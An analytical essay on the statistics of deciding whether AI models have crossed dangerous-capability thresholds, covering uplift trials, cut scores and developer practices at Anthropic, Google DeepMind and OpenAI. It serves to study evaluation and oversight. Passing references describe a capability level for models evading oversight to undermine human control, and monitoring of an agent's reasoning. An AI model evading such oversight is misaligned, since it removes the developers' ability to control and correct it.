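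Counting every prompt as an independent trial can exaggerate the evidence. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, has completed one trial. Prompts written from the same template also provide overlapping evidence. The usual correction, which is approximate, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a developer needs about 570 prompts to get as much information as 299 independent ones would give (own arithmetic).

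The resulting limit applies to the kind of prompts in the test. Extending it to real use requires an assumption about how similar test prompts are to real ones. Prompts in two popular test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the sets represent real attackers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) also proves that a limit established by even the strictest test does not cover what an adaptive attacker may do after the assessment ends.

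### Is a near miss harmless?

A critic could object that the cost rule overstates the harm of missing a model just above the threshold. A model one point above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one a point below it, so failing to flag it should do hardly any harm.

Ability is continuous, and nothing in the model changes at the threshold. But the developer knows only that the observed score was close to the threshold, and the true score may be further away. If a model scores 48, there is a 34 percent chance that its true score is above 50, and in that case it exceeds 50 by 3.3 points on average (own arithmetic, flat prior). If elicitation was weak, the model's real ability could be much further above the threshold.

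Small errors can also accumulate. A developer that clears each new model because it barely differs from the last one cleared can end up with models far above the threshold without making a single large error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a similar "boiling frog" dynamic. Many organisations judge a model by the risk it adds to a baseline, and if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can rise unnoticed.

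A loss function specifies how serious an error is at each true score. The rule so far uses a fixed loss, which treats all false negatives as equally serious. Van der Linden and Mellenbergh's *Optimal cutting scores using a linear loss function* instead calculates the best cut for a loss that changes in proportion to the distance from the standard. Mellenbergh and van der Linden's *Decisions Based on Tests* uses a linear loss with two parts, a constant amount for each decision and an amount that grows with distance. Van der Linden's *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests* also considers a loss that follows an S-shaped curve.

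Even if the critic is entirely right, and the loss is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to distance on both sides, 20 times as fast for false negatives, the best working cut is still 1.16 standard errors below the nominal one, compared with 1.67 under a fixed loss. On a test of 100 tasks, the cut is 44.2 instead of 41.7, so the choice of loss function changes the verdict only for scores of 42, 43 and 44. With the proportional loss, the developer flags 56 percent of models one standard error below the threshold instead of 75 percent, and 20 percent of models two standard errors below it instead of 37 percent (own arithmetic, flat prior).

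The better loss function depends on how the safeguards work. If safeguards are added in steps, such as closer monitoring at one score and stricter filters at a higher one, a small error leaves the model with slightly too little or too much protection, so a loss that grows with the size of the error works well. At many thresholds, though, a whole set of safeguards takes effect at once. A fixed loss is better there, because a developer that misses a crossing withholds the same protection whether the model is one point over the threshold or ten, and a false positive imposes the whole set however far below the threshold the model is. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) also uses a fixed loss for manufacturing, because engineers normally approve or reject a process at a threshold and can apply such a loss directly.

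A fixed loss for false negatives may even be too small, because a more capable unprotected model can do more damage. Adding a term that grows with capability to the false-negative loss alone would lower the working cut further.

The objection is strongest if the threshold marks the exact point at which safeguards become worthwhile, because misclassifying a model close to the threshold then does almost no harm in either direction. Thresholds that describe help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be at that point, because safeguards against such harm would be worth having at a somewhat lower level of capability. A developer that agrees should lower the threshold itself and then set the working cut below the new threshold.

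## How close was Claude Opus 4 to its biological-weapons threshold?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. The capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. In the trial that most closely matched this description, Opus 4 scored about 10 percent below the lower of two cut scores. The trial was too small to show whether the model's true score was above or below that cut.

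Anthropic called the stronger safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. Most of its tests were therefore attempts to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

### A ratio between two small groups

In the trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, a second also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and a third had Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% ± 13% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53.

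Anthropic considered the added risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 and significant from 5. Claude Opus 4's score of 2.53 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

How much chance error the ratio contains depends on what "±" means, and Anthropic's description of the trial does not define it. For any meaning, the error can be calculated approximately from the standard errors of the two group averages:

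standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √( (SE₁ / 25)² + (SE₂ / 63)² )

If 13 is the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people, both standard errors are 13 / √9, or 4.3 points. The formula then gives 0.19, and the 95 percent interval runs from the ratio divided by 1.44 to the ratio times 1.44. The table shows this interpretation and two others (my calculations, assuming no prior expectation).

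| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for the uplift | Chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 | Chance that it is above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.01% |
| 95% margin around the group average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 0.8% |
| Standard error of the group average | 0.8 to 7.5 | 43% | 11% |

All three intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable uplift. It also could not establish a significant one, because all three intervals start far below 5. The first two intervals exclude an uplift of 5. The third shows almost nothing, because it includes even an uplift below 1, which would mean the model made people's plans worse.

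The third reading, that "±" means a standard error, is unlikely. In an earlier trial of the same kind, Anthropic reported 50% ± 21% for people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If 21 points were the standard error for a group of nine, individual scores would have a standard deviation of 63 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100 (own arithmetic). A table by Vaccaro and colleagues marks the uplift from Opus 4 as statistically significant and the uplift of 1.70 from Sonnet 4 as not significant. Sonnet 4's group scored 42% ± 11%. That is 3.0 standard errors above the internet group if "±" means a standard deviation, but only 1.96, right at the usual limit for significance, if it means a 95 percent margin (own arithmetic). The second reading, a 95 percent margin, therefore fits best.

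On either of the first two readings, the rule for weighing unequal errors favours the stronger safeguards once a false negative is about 2.5 times as bad as a false positive (own arithmetic).

### What could have moved the result across the cut

If the internet group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8. The internet group accounts for about 86 percent of the variance in the ratio, because an error of a few points is a much larger share of 25 than of 63. Tripling that group to 27 people would narrow the first interval in the table to about 2.0 to 3.2, while tripling the Opus 4 group would hardly change it. If the true uplift is 2.53, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group to rule out 2.8 with a 5 percent risk of error on the first reading, and more than twice as many on the second (own arithmetic).

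The marking also made a large difference. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the figure fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its marking rubric. Anthropic kept the cuts at 2.8 and 5. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well above the lower cut (own arithmetic). The change may not have affected both models equally, but a shift of this size is larger than the 10 percent gap between Opus 4 and the lower cut.

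For the earlier trial, Anthropic had also set cutoffs in advance for the assisted group's average score. An average of 80 percent would indicate that a model had reached the threshold, and one below 50 percent would suggest mistakes in several key steps. Opus 4's 63 percent is between the two. These cutoffs have the advantage of not depending on the internet group's noisy scores, but they do not measure how much a model improves on what people can find online.

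### Tests that pointed in different directions

Anthropic ran several other tests for the same threshold. The table shows those with published cuts and comparable results for both models.

| Test | Cut score | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plans | Uplift of 2.8 (acceptable up to here) and 5 (significant risk) | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
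| Second long task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 knowledge questions | 27 answered at least as well as experts | 17 | 17 |
| Questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

The knowledge questions gave the clearest below-threshold result. A model that could really match experts on 27 of 33 such questions would score 17 or lower in fewer than one in 10,000 tests (own calculation, assuming independent questions). But Anthropic considers the scoring unreliable because people mark the answers. It reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its release and 18 in the later comparison with Opus 4. A one-question difference would not change the result for a model ten questions below the threshold, but a marker who was consistently too strict could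 still have produced a false negative.

The questions with images did not help determine whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored above the experts on them and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3 safeguards. A positive result on a test is not evidence that a model has crossed a threshold if models the developer considers safely below it get the same result.

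### The best of five attempts

On the first long task, Opus 4 scored above the cut for ruling the threshold in. But Anthropic reported a "max of 5" score for that task and a "pass@5" score for the second, so both figures credit the model for its best attempts. If the first figure is the highest of five total scores, and single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five would be about 12 points above the average. A score of 83 would then correspond to an average of about 71, which is between the two cuts (own arithmetic).

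For the second task, the average success rate in a single attempt could range from 22 percent, if the model has the same chance on every part, to 72 percent, if it always solves some parts and never solves the others (own arithmetic). The scores on this task were also the highest among several training checkpoints, which biases them further upward because some checkpoints will have scored high by chance.

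When only the best attempt at each question counts, extra attempts can only raise a model's score. This makes the method a cautious way to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but weaker evidence that it has, especially if the person using the model can't tell which attempt worked. For this reason, Anthropic preferred the average score on a test of creative biology questions aimed at a higher threshold. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that test and scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question.

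### How should a developer combine several tests?

Based on the table of results, Opus 4 is above the threshold if a high enough result on any one test triggers safeguards, but below it if the results on every test have to be high enough. Under the first rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also above the threshold, because of the questions with images.

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 10 percent chance of flagging a model below the threshold and a 30 percent chance of missing one above it. Under the "any" rule, the probability of a false positive is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and the probability that all five tests miss a model above the threshold is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. Other rules balance these two errors differently (own arithmetic; the last row assumes equally precise tests with bell-shaped errors).

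| Verdict of "above" requires | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A positive result on the only test | 10% | 30% |
| A positive result on any of five tests | 41% | 0.2% |
| Positive results on at least two of five | 8% | 3% |
| Positive results on at least three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| Positive results on all five | 0.001% | 83% |
| A high average over the five tests | 10% | 0.3% |

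Requiring two positive results is better than using one test in both respects. Averaging the scores is better still because it takes into account how far each score is from the cutoff, not only which side it is on. But averaging makes sense only if the tests measure much the same ability. Otherwise, a low score in one area could offset a dangerously high score in another.

Real tests of one model are not independent, because poor elicitation can lower every score and a model that knows a subject well will benefit on every test that draws on it. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the "any" rule produces 29 percent false positives instead of 41, and 5.5 percent false negatives instead of 0.2 (own arithmetic). If the errors were perfectly correlated, five tests would be no better than one.

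A developer can reduce false positives under the "any" rule by making each test stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 10 percent, each of five independent tests can have a rate of only about 2.1 percent. If the errors follow bell curves, the stricter cutoffs raise each test's miss rate from 30 to 59 percent, and the chance that all five miss rises from 0.2 to about 7 percent. Requiring two positive results with the original cutoffs gives lower rates of both errors than the stricter "any" rule (own arithmetic). Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected results side by side, so that a correction can't hide a warning.

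If one negative result is enough to clear a model, a correction makes the developer more cautious, as with the tests of absence described earlier. Anthropic's threshold involves a long series of difficult steps, so a model's failure at an essential step could in principle be enough to clear it, but only if the test is reliable and the person using the model couldn't get past that step another way.

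Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its scaling policy made the decision by reviewing all the evidence rather than by counting tests. That evidence included conversations in which Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some areas. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because of the model's "clearly superior performance" over Claude 3.7 Sonnet on key evaluations. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already put a "substantial probability" on its next model needing the stronger safeguards. Given that expectation, a result slightly below a cutoff was weak grounds for concluding that Opus 4 didn't need them.

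### Why Sonnet 4 got the opposite verdict

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards, although the model scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the long tasks. Both scores are in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule calls for additional evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that Sonnet 4 remained below the cutoff for ruling the threshold in, but ruling it out would have required scores below 50 percent.

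The verdict therefore depended on other evidence, and the planning trial supports that verdict. If "±" means a standard deviation, the 95 percent interval for Sonnet 4's uplift is about 1.2 to 2.5, and the chance that the true uplift is above 2.8 is less than 1 percent. If it means a 95 percent margin of error, the interval is 0.9 to 3.0 and the chance is about 4 percent (own arithmetic). That 4 percent is just under the 4.8 percent at which the cost rule would require safeguards if a false negative were 20 times as bad as a false positive. Deloitte's specialists also found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

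The trial used an earlier checkpoint of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. People using the released model would have had to score 70 percent, more than the Opus 4 group did, for the uplift to reach 2.8, so the earlier checkpoint alone probably didn't reverse the verdict. But the margin of safety was smaller. On the standard deviation reading, an average of 48 percent instead of 42 would have brought the top of the interval up to 2.8 (own arithmetic).

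### Criticism from outside

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that Anthropic explains neither how it chose the cuts nor how Deloitte's rubric works. They also point out that five times the internet group's 25 percent would be 125 percent. If 100 percent is the highest possible score, the largest possible uplift in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the upper cut of 5. Anthropic had an alternative cut, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, so it may still have been possible to conclude that a model had reached the threshold. But a ratio cut becomes harder to reach as the internet group's score rises, and an uplift of 5 is impossible once that score exceeds 20 percent.

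Ho and Berg acknowledge that secrecy about biological details is reasonable, but they doubt that it explains why Anthropic left out basic information such as the range of possible scores. They conclude that the tests of the time did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they consider Anthropic's precaution largely justified because the tests could not rule out the danger. This is consistent with the intervals above, which allow the true uplift to be above or below 2.8.

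Anthropic at least published enough for others to check its reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Anthropic derived the cutoffs of 2.8 and 5 for a "real-world" trial but applied them to written plans, which it called a much weaker stand-in. It considered this cautious, but a plan that scores 63 points is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. If only plans without such failures had counted, both groups would have scored zero and the ratio would have been undefined. Uplift also depends on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues list a later Anthropic trial, with a different task, in which Opus 4's uplift was 1.82.

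### What happened in a real laboratory

Laboratory evidence was scarce when Anthropic made its decision. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. The pilot found no sign of uplift, but people without AI also did surprisingly well, and with only eight participants it could have detected only a very large effect. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

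The Forum also helped fund the 153-participant trial mentioned earlier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of laboratory tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

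Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers therefore pooled the data from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests a modest benefit that final completion rates did not show.

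Both intervals end at 2.62, just below Anthropic's lower cut of 2.8, but this does not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, because Hong and colleagues measured the share of people who completed laboratory tasks, while Anthropic compared average marks for written plans. The factor of 1.42 is also for a single typical task, while the cut of 2.8 is for total uplift. If AI raised success by a factor of 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would raise success on the whole sequence by a factor of about 2.9 (own arithmetic). The trial did not find such an accumulation, and its estimate for the core sequence, using the combined data, was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

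The laboratory trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It did not test Opus 4 specifically, since participants could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many participants made limited use of the models. Forty percent never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. More practised users might have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

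## What do AI developers do when they cannot tell whether a threshold is crossed?

Developers usually add safeguards without settling the question. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI has assigned models to the higher level when it was unsure. Google DeepMind sets an alert level below the threshold and investigates when a model reaches it. Each practice reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and the companies' documents contain no estimates of how many of either to expect.

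### Google DeepMind's early alarm

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the safety buffer described earlier rests on the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

The assumption fails if the buffer is too small. Suppose the alert is at 40, the critical level is at 50, and a model scores 39 with a standard error of 5. Its true score has a 16 percent chance of being 44 or more. If the next model gains 6 points before the next regular test, it has the same chance of crossing the critical level unnoticed (own arithmetic, assuming a flat prior).

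Scores can rise sharply from one model generation to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Better elicitation may explain part of the gain, because Gemini 3 Pro had more tools and could take more steps.

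Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one of Gemini 3 Pro's 75 attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds on only 3 percent of attempts would get credit in about 90 percent of 75-attempt tests (own arithmetic). Google DeepMind also counted two challenges on which the model found an unintended shortcut, because experts thought it could probably have solved them without it. Both choices make a false negative less likely.

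The 11 solved challenges put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, though the report's text doesn't give the score that triggers the alert. Google DeepMind still judged the model to be below the critical level, mainly because it could not finish any of 13 newer challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks. If those 13 are a random sample of such attacks, the model might still be able to complete up to about 21 percent of all such attacks (95 percent confidence limit, own arithmetic).

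Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was stronger at cybersecurity. It also reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind again found it below the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already triggered the alert in 2025, so the alert could no longer show whether newer models were getting closer to the critical level. Google DeepMind relied on the additional tests to judge each new model.

The framework lets Google DeepMind update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold makes the alert useful again, but a company that only wanted fewer alerts would also raise it.

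Google DeepMind's biology and chemistry alerts are hard to compare because the definitions changed. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but ruled this out after further analysis. The company then revised its framework, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning.

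Google DeepMind may be right that the new alert is better calibrated to real harm, but readers can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have triggered the old one. The company kept safeguards in place anyway, so the change did not leave the model unprotected.

### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its Frontier Safety Framework. These are easy to confuse with alert thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, an alert warns that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is itself a capability threshold, for less extreme harm.

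One tracked level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the critical level, it concerns attackers with low to medium resources, but the harm is "significant but not severe". The other tracked level covers models that might understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model that reaches a tracked level gets its own risk assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

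Graded levels make a mistake less serious but not less frequent, because a developer that wrongly places a model below the critical level may still apply the tracked level's safeguards. With a single cutoff at 50 and a standard error of 5, a model with a true score of 45 is misclassified 16 percent of the time. If the developer adds a second cutoff at 40, the model lands in the wrong category 32 percent of the time, split evenly between too high and too low (own arithmetic).

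Graded levels also need clear boundaries. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm, or which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level for evading oversight. That level's definition includes the words "cannot rule out", so a model can count as having reached it because of doubt alone.

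Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses the new levels, with separate assessments against critical and tracked levels for weapons and for loss of control. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's summary says it cannot rule out that various thresholds have been crossed. Thezvi often found no way to tell what the scores in the 217-page safety report meant.

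### Anthropic's rule: safeguards unless the threshold can be ruled out

The rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4 protects the public without anyone having to settle a scientific dispute before a release. It also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests. If the threshold is 50 and the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold is limited to 5 percent, a developer using 25 tasks can clear only models that score below about 34, but with 1,600 tasks it can clear those that score below about 48 (own arithmetic). If safeguards required proof of danger instead, a developer with a poor test would rarely have to apply them.

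The rule's weakness is that it stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on the available tests. Every new model then gets the safeguards, whether it needs them or not, until someone develops a harder test.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards call the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons CB-1 and the threshold for novel ones CB-2. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be above CB-1 but below CB-2, although without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic introduced protective measures for both levels. It later reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1.

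A "below" verdict at CB-2 thus no longer leaves a model without protection, so a false negative is less dangerous. But because the verdict did not require these measures, Anthropic has more freedom to weaken them later.

The evidence needed for CB-2 also favours a "below" verdict. Since nobody can test the whole process, a developer can conclude "below" by pointing to one step the model can't do, but needs evidence on every step to conclude "above". If there are ten steps and each test has a 90 percent chance of revealing an ability the model has, a model capable of all ten steps would pass all ten tests only 35 percent of the time (own arithmetic, assuming independent tests). A developer could reduce this problem by committing in advance to intermediate levels based on things it can measure, such as how often experts have to correct the model's instructions.

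### OpenAI's precautionary assignments

In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. It was the first model OpenAI launched at that level. A High label makes clear to everyone who works with the model which safeguards apply, but it doesn't show whether the developer found the capability or only failed to rule it out. If OpenAI and Anthropic require the same confidence before they rule out a threshold, their two practices have the same error rates.

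OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" and "Critical" as separate findings for Astra. On August 7, after a few days of evaluations, it decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had. A model can meet this threshold by exploiting unknown flaws, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

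Before reaching a final verdict, OpenAI tightened access to networks and tools and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including the model's written reasoning. If OpenAI had waited for the September verdict, a Critical model would have been under weaker controls for another 25 days. Later evidence confirmed the August warning, but one confirmed case is weak evidence of how often such warnings are right.

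In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Results like these leave much less doubt about whether a threshold has been crossed than a score close to it does. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers, so a Critical rating restricts access but does not prevent a release.

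### What each practice does to the two errors

The table shows the probability that a model gets safeguards under each rule, for a test with a threshold of 50 and a standard error of 5. The "unless ruled out" rule allows a 5 percent risk of clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold, which puts its cutoff at 41.8. The alarm is set at 40, and in the last column a model that triggers it takes a second test of 400 tasks with a cutoff of 50 (own arithmetic).

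| True score | Fixed cut of 50 | Unless ruled out, or precautionary assignment | As soon as the alarm goes off | Only if a second test confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.1% | 9% | 16% | practically 0 |
| 45 | 16% | 74% | 84% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| 55 | 84% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98% |

An alarm helps with a borderline model only if the developer adds safeguards when the alarm goes off. If the developer waits for a second test to confirm the result, a model exactly at the threshold goes without safeguards about half the time, the same as with a fixed cutoff and no alarm. The second test mainly reduces false positives.

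Google DeepMind applies safeguards in cybersecurity after an alert, so its practice is closest to the alarm column. The protection may still be weaker than at the critical level, where it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

These probabilities are hypothetical because the developers don't publish real ones. Google DeepMind's framework and its reports on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't give an error rate for the verdicts or a figure for how much worse one error is than the other. Anthropic's announcement of its new policy and OpenAI's August statement on Astra don't either. One cost of a false positive is public, since Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A developer could reveal how much worse it considers one error than the other, without estimating any damage, by stating how confident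 it must be to rule out a threshold.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy in February, it also assessed the earlier versions. It had hoped that thresholds would make it build better safeguards, and that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It considers the first hope largely fulfilled. Its stronger safeguards proved feasible at reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first.

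Anthropic found that models were clearly approaching a threshold, but it could not definitively tell whether they had passed it. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were ready.

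Anthropic took precautions, which protected its own releases but gave others only a weak reason to act. A developer can decide that a small chance of danger justifies a burden it will bear itself, but others may weigh the errors differently. In the earlier example, a score of 42 justifies safeguards at a cost ratio of 20, but a government that uses a ratio of 5 would not act on it.

Companies may agree more about where thresholds should be than about which models have crossed them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among its member companies on the core cybersecurity thresholds. Even if companies agreed completely on a threshold, they would still have to determine whether a model near it had crossed it.

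### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's earlier policy required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. Anthropic had left the highest safety levels largely undefined, and by 2026 it believed that a company acting alone might be unable to implement their safeguards. It could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

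Version 3 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry and introduced two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for safeguards. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together, and how far Anthropic's measures fall short of what it recommends for the whole industry. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

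This gives readers more information about a borderline model than a verdict of "above" or "below" would, and it reduces the number of binding verdicts a company can get wrong. But it also makes the policy harder to enforce, because outsiders have fewer clear rules to hold the company to and missing a goal in the roadmap does not breach a commitment.

### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

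The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. The Code gives weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments as examples of factors that affect how reliable an assessment is. It does not specify how large the margin should be.

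Google DeepMind says it also applies a safety margin for uncertainty, including the limits of its evaluations, but it doesn't give the margin's size either. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, but warned that the example may not fully comply with the Code.

A safety margin of unknown size may be too small. In the earlier example with a cost ratio of 20, a test of 100 tasks needed a margin of about 15 points to cover both chance error and possible weak elicitation, so a 5-point margin would be inadequate. Publishing separate amounts for chance error, weak elicitation and progress expected before the next test would be more informative.

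The Code's reference to past accuracy suggests a way for a developer to roughly estimate how often its "below" verdicts are wrong. A year after those verdicts, the developer could retest the models with better tools and calculate the share that turn out to be above the threshold.

### A fixed cut or overall judgement?

A developer that announces a fixed cutoff in advance can't move it unnoticed after seeing the score, and outsiders can check the verdict if the developer publishes the result. But tests become outdated. If Google DeepMind had set the critical level at solving 10 of its 12 hard challenges, Gemini 3 Pro would have been above it even though it couldn't complete any of the simulated attacks. Reviewers who use judgement can recognise such a mismatch and combine evidence from several tests.

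But the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that would be worse off if they said it had. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. For misuse risks, its framework also lets reviewers consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, because a new model adds less risk when such models are already available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also points out that the framework doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

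Even slight pressure can matter. In the example with a working cut of 41.8, if reviewers find reasons to clear models that score up to 45, the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 5 to 16 percent (own arithmetic).

The best-known cases do not show developers favouring profit when they were unsure. Anthropic applied costlier safeguards to Opus 4 without being sure the model needed them, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had reached a final verdict. But companies have good reason to publicise their caution, while a "below threshold" verdict influenced by commercial pressure would look like any other. These cases therefore don't show how often such pressure changes a decision.

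A developer could keep much of the benefit of both approaches by letting judgement override a fixed cut in one direction only. Reviewers could add safeguards to a model that scored below the cut, but not remove them from a model that scored above it. This would produce more false positives from outdated tests. To avoid them, the developer would have to replace an outdated test, and choose the cut for the new one, before testing the next model.

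Shared rules could also reduce the commercial pressure. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each further capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to be the closest thing to an IQ score for a model and suggests combining it with other tests.

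A developer can measure perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, on so much text that chance error would be tiny and two tests would nearly always agree. But perplexity is only loosely related to any particular dangerous ability, so a verdict based on it alone could be highly consistent and still wrong. RBC-Ukraine reports that developers would first have to show that they can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. That requirement also needs a cut score, and a developer can misjudge whether its monitoring meets the requirement.
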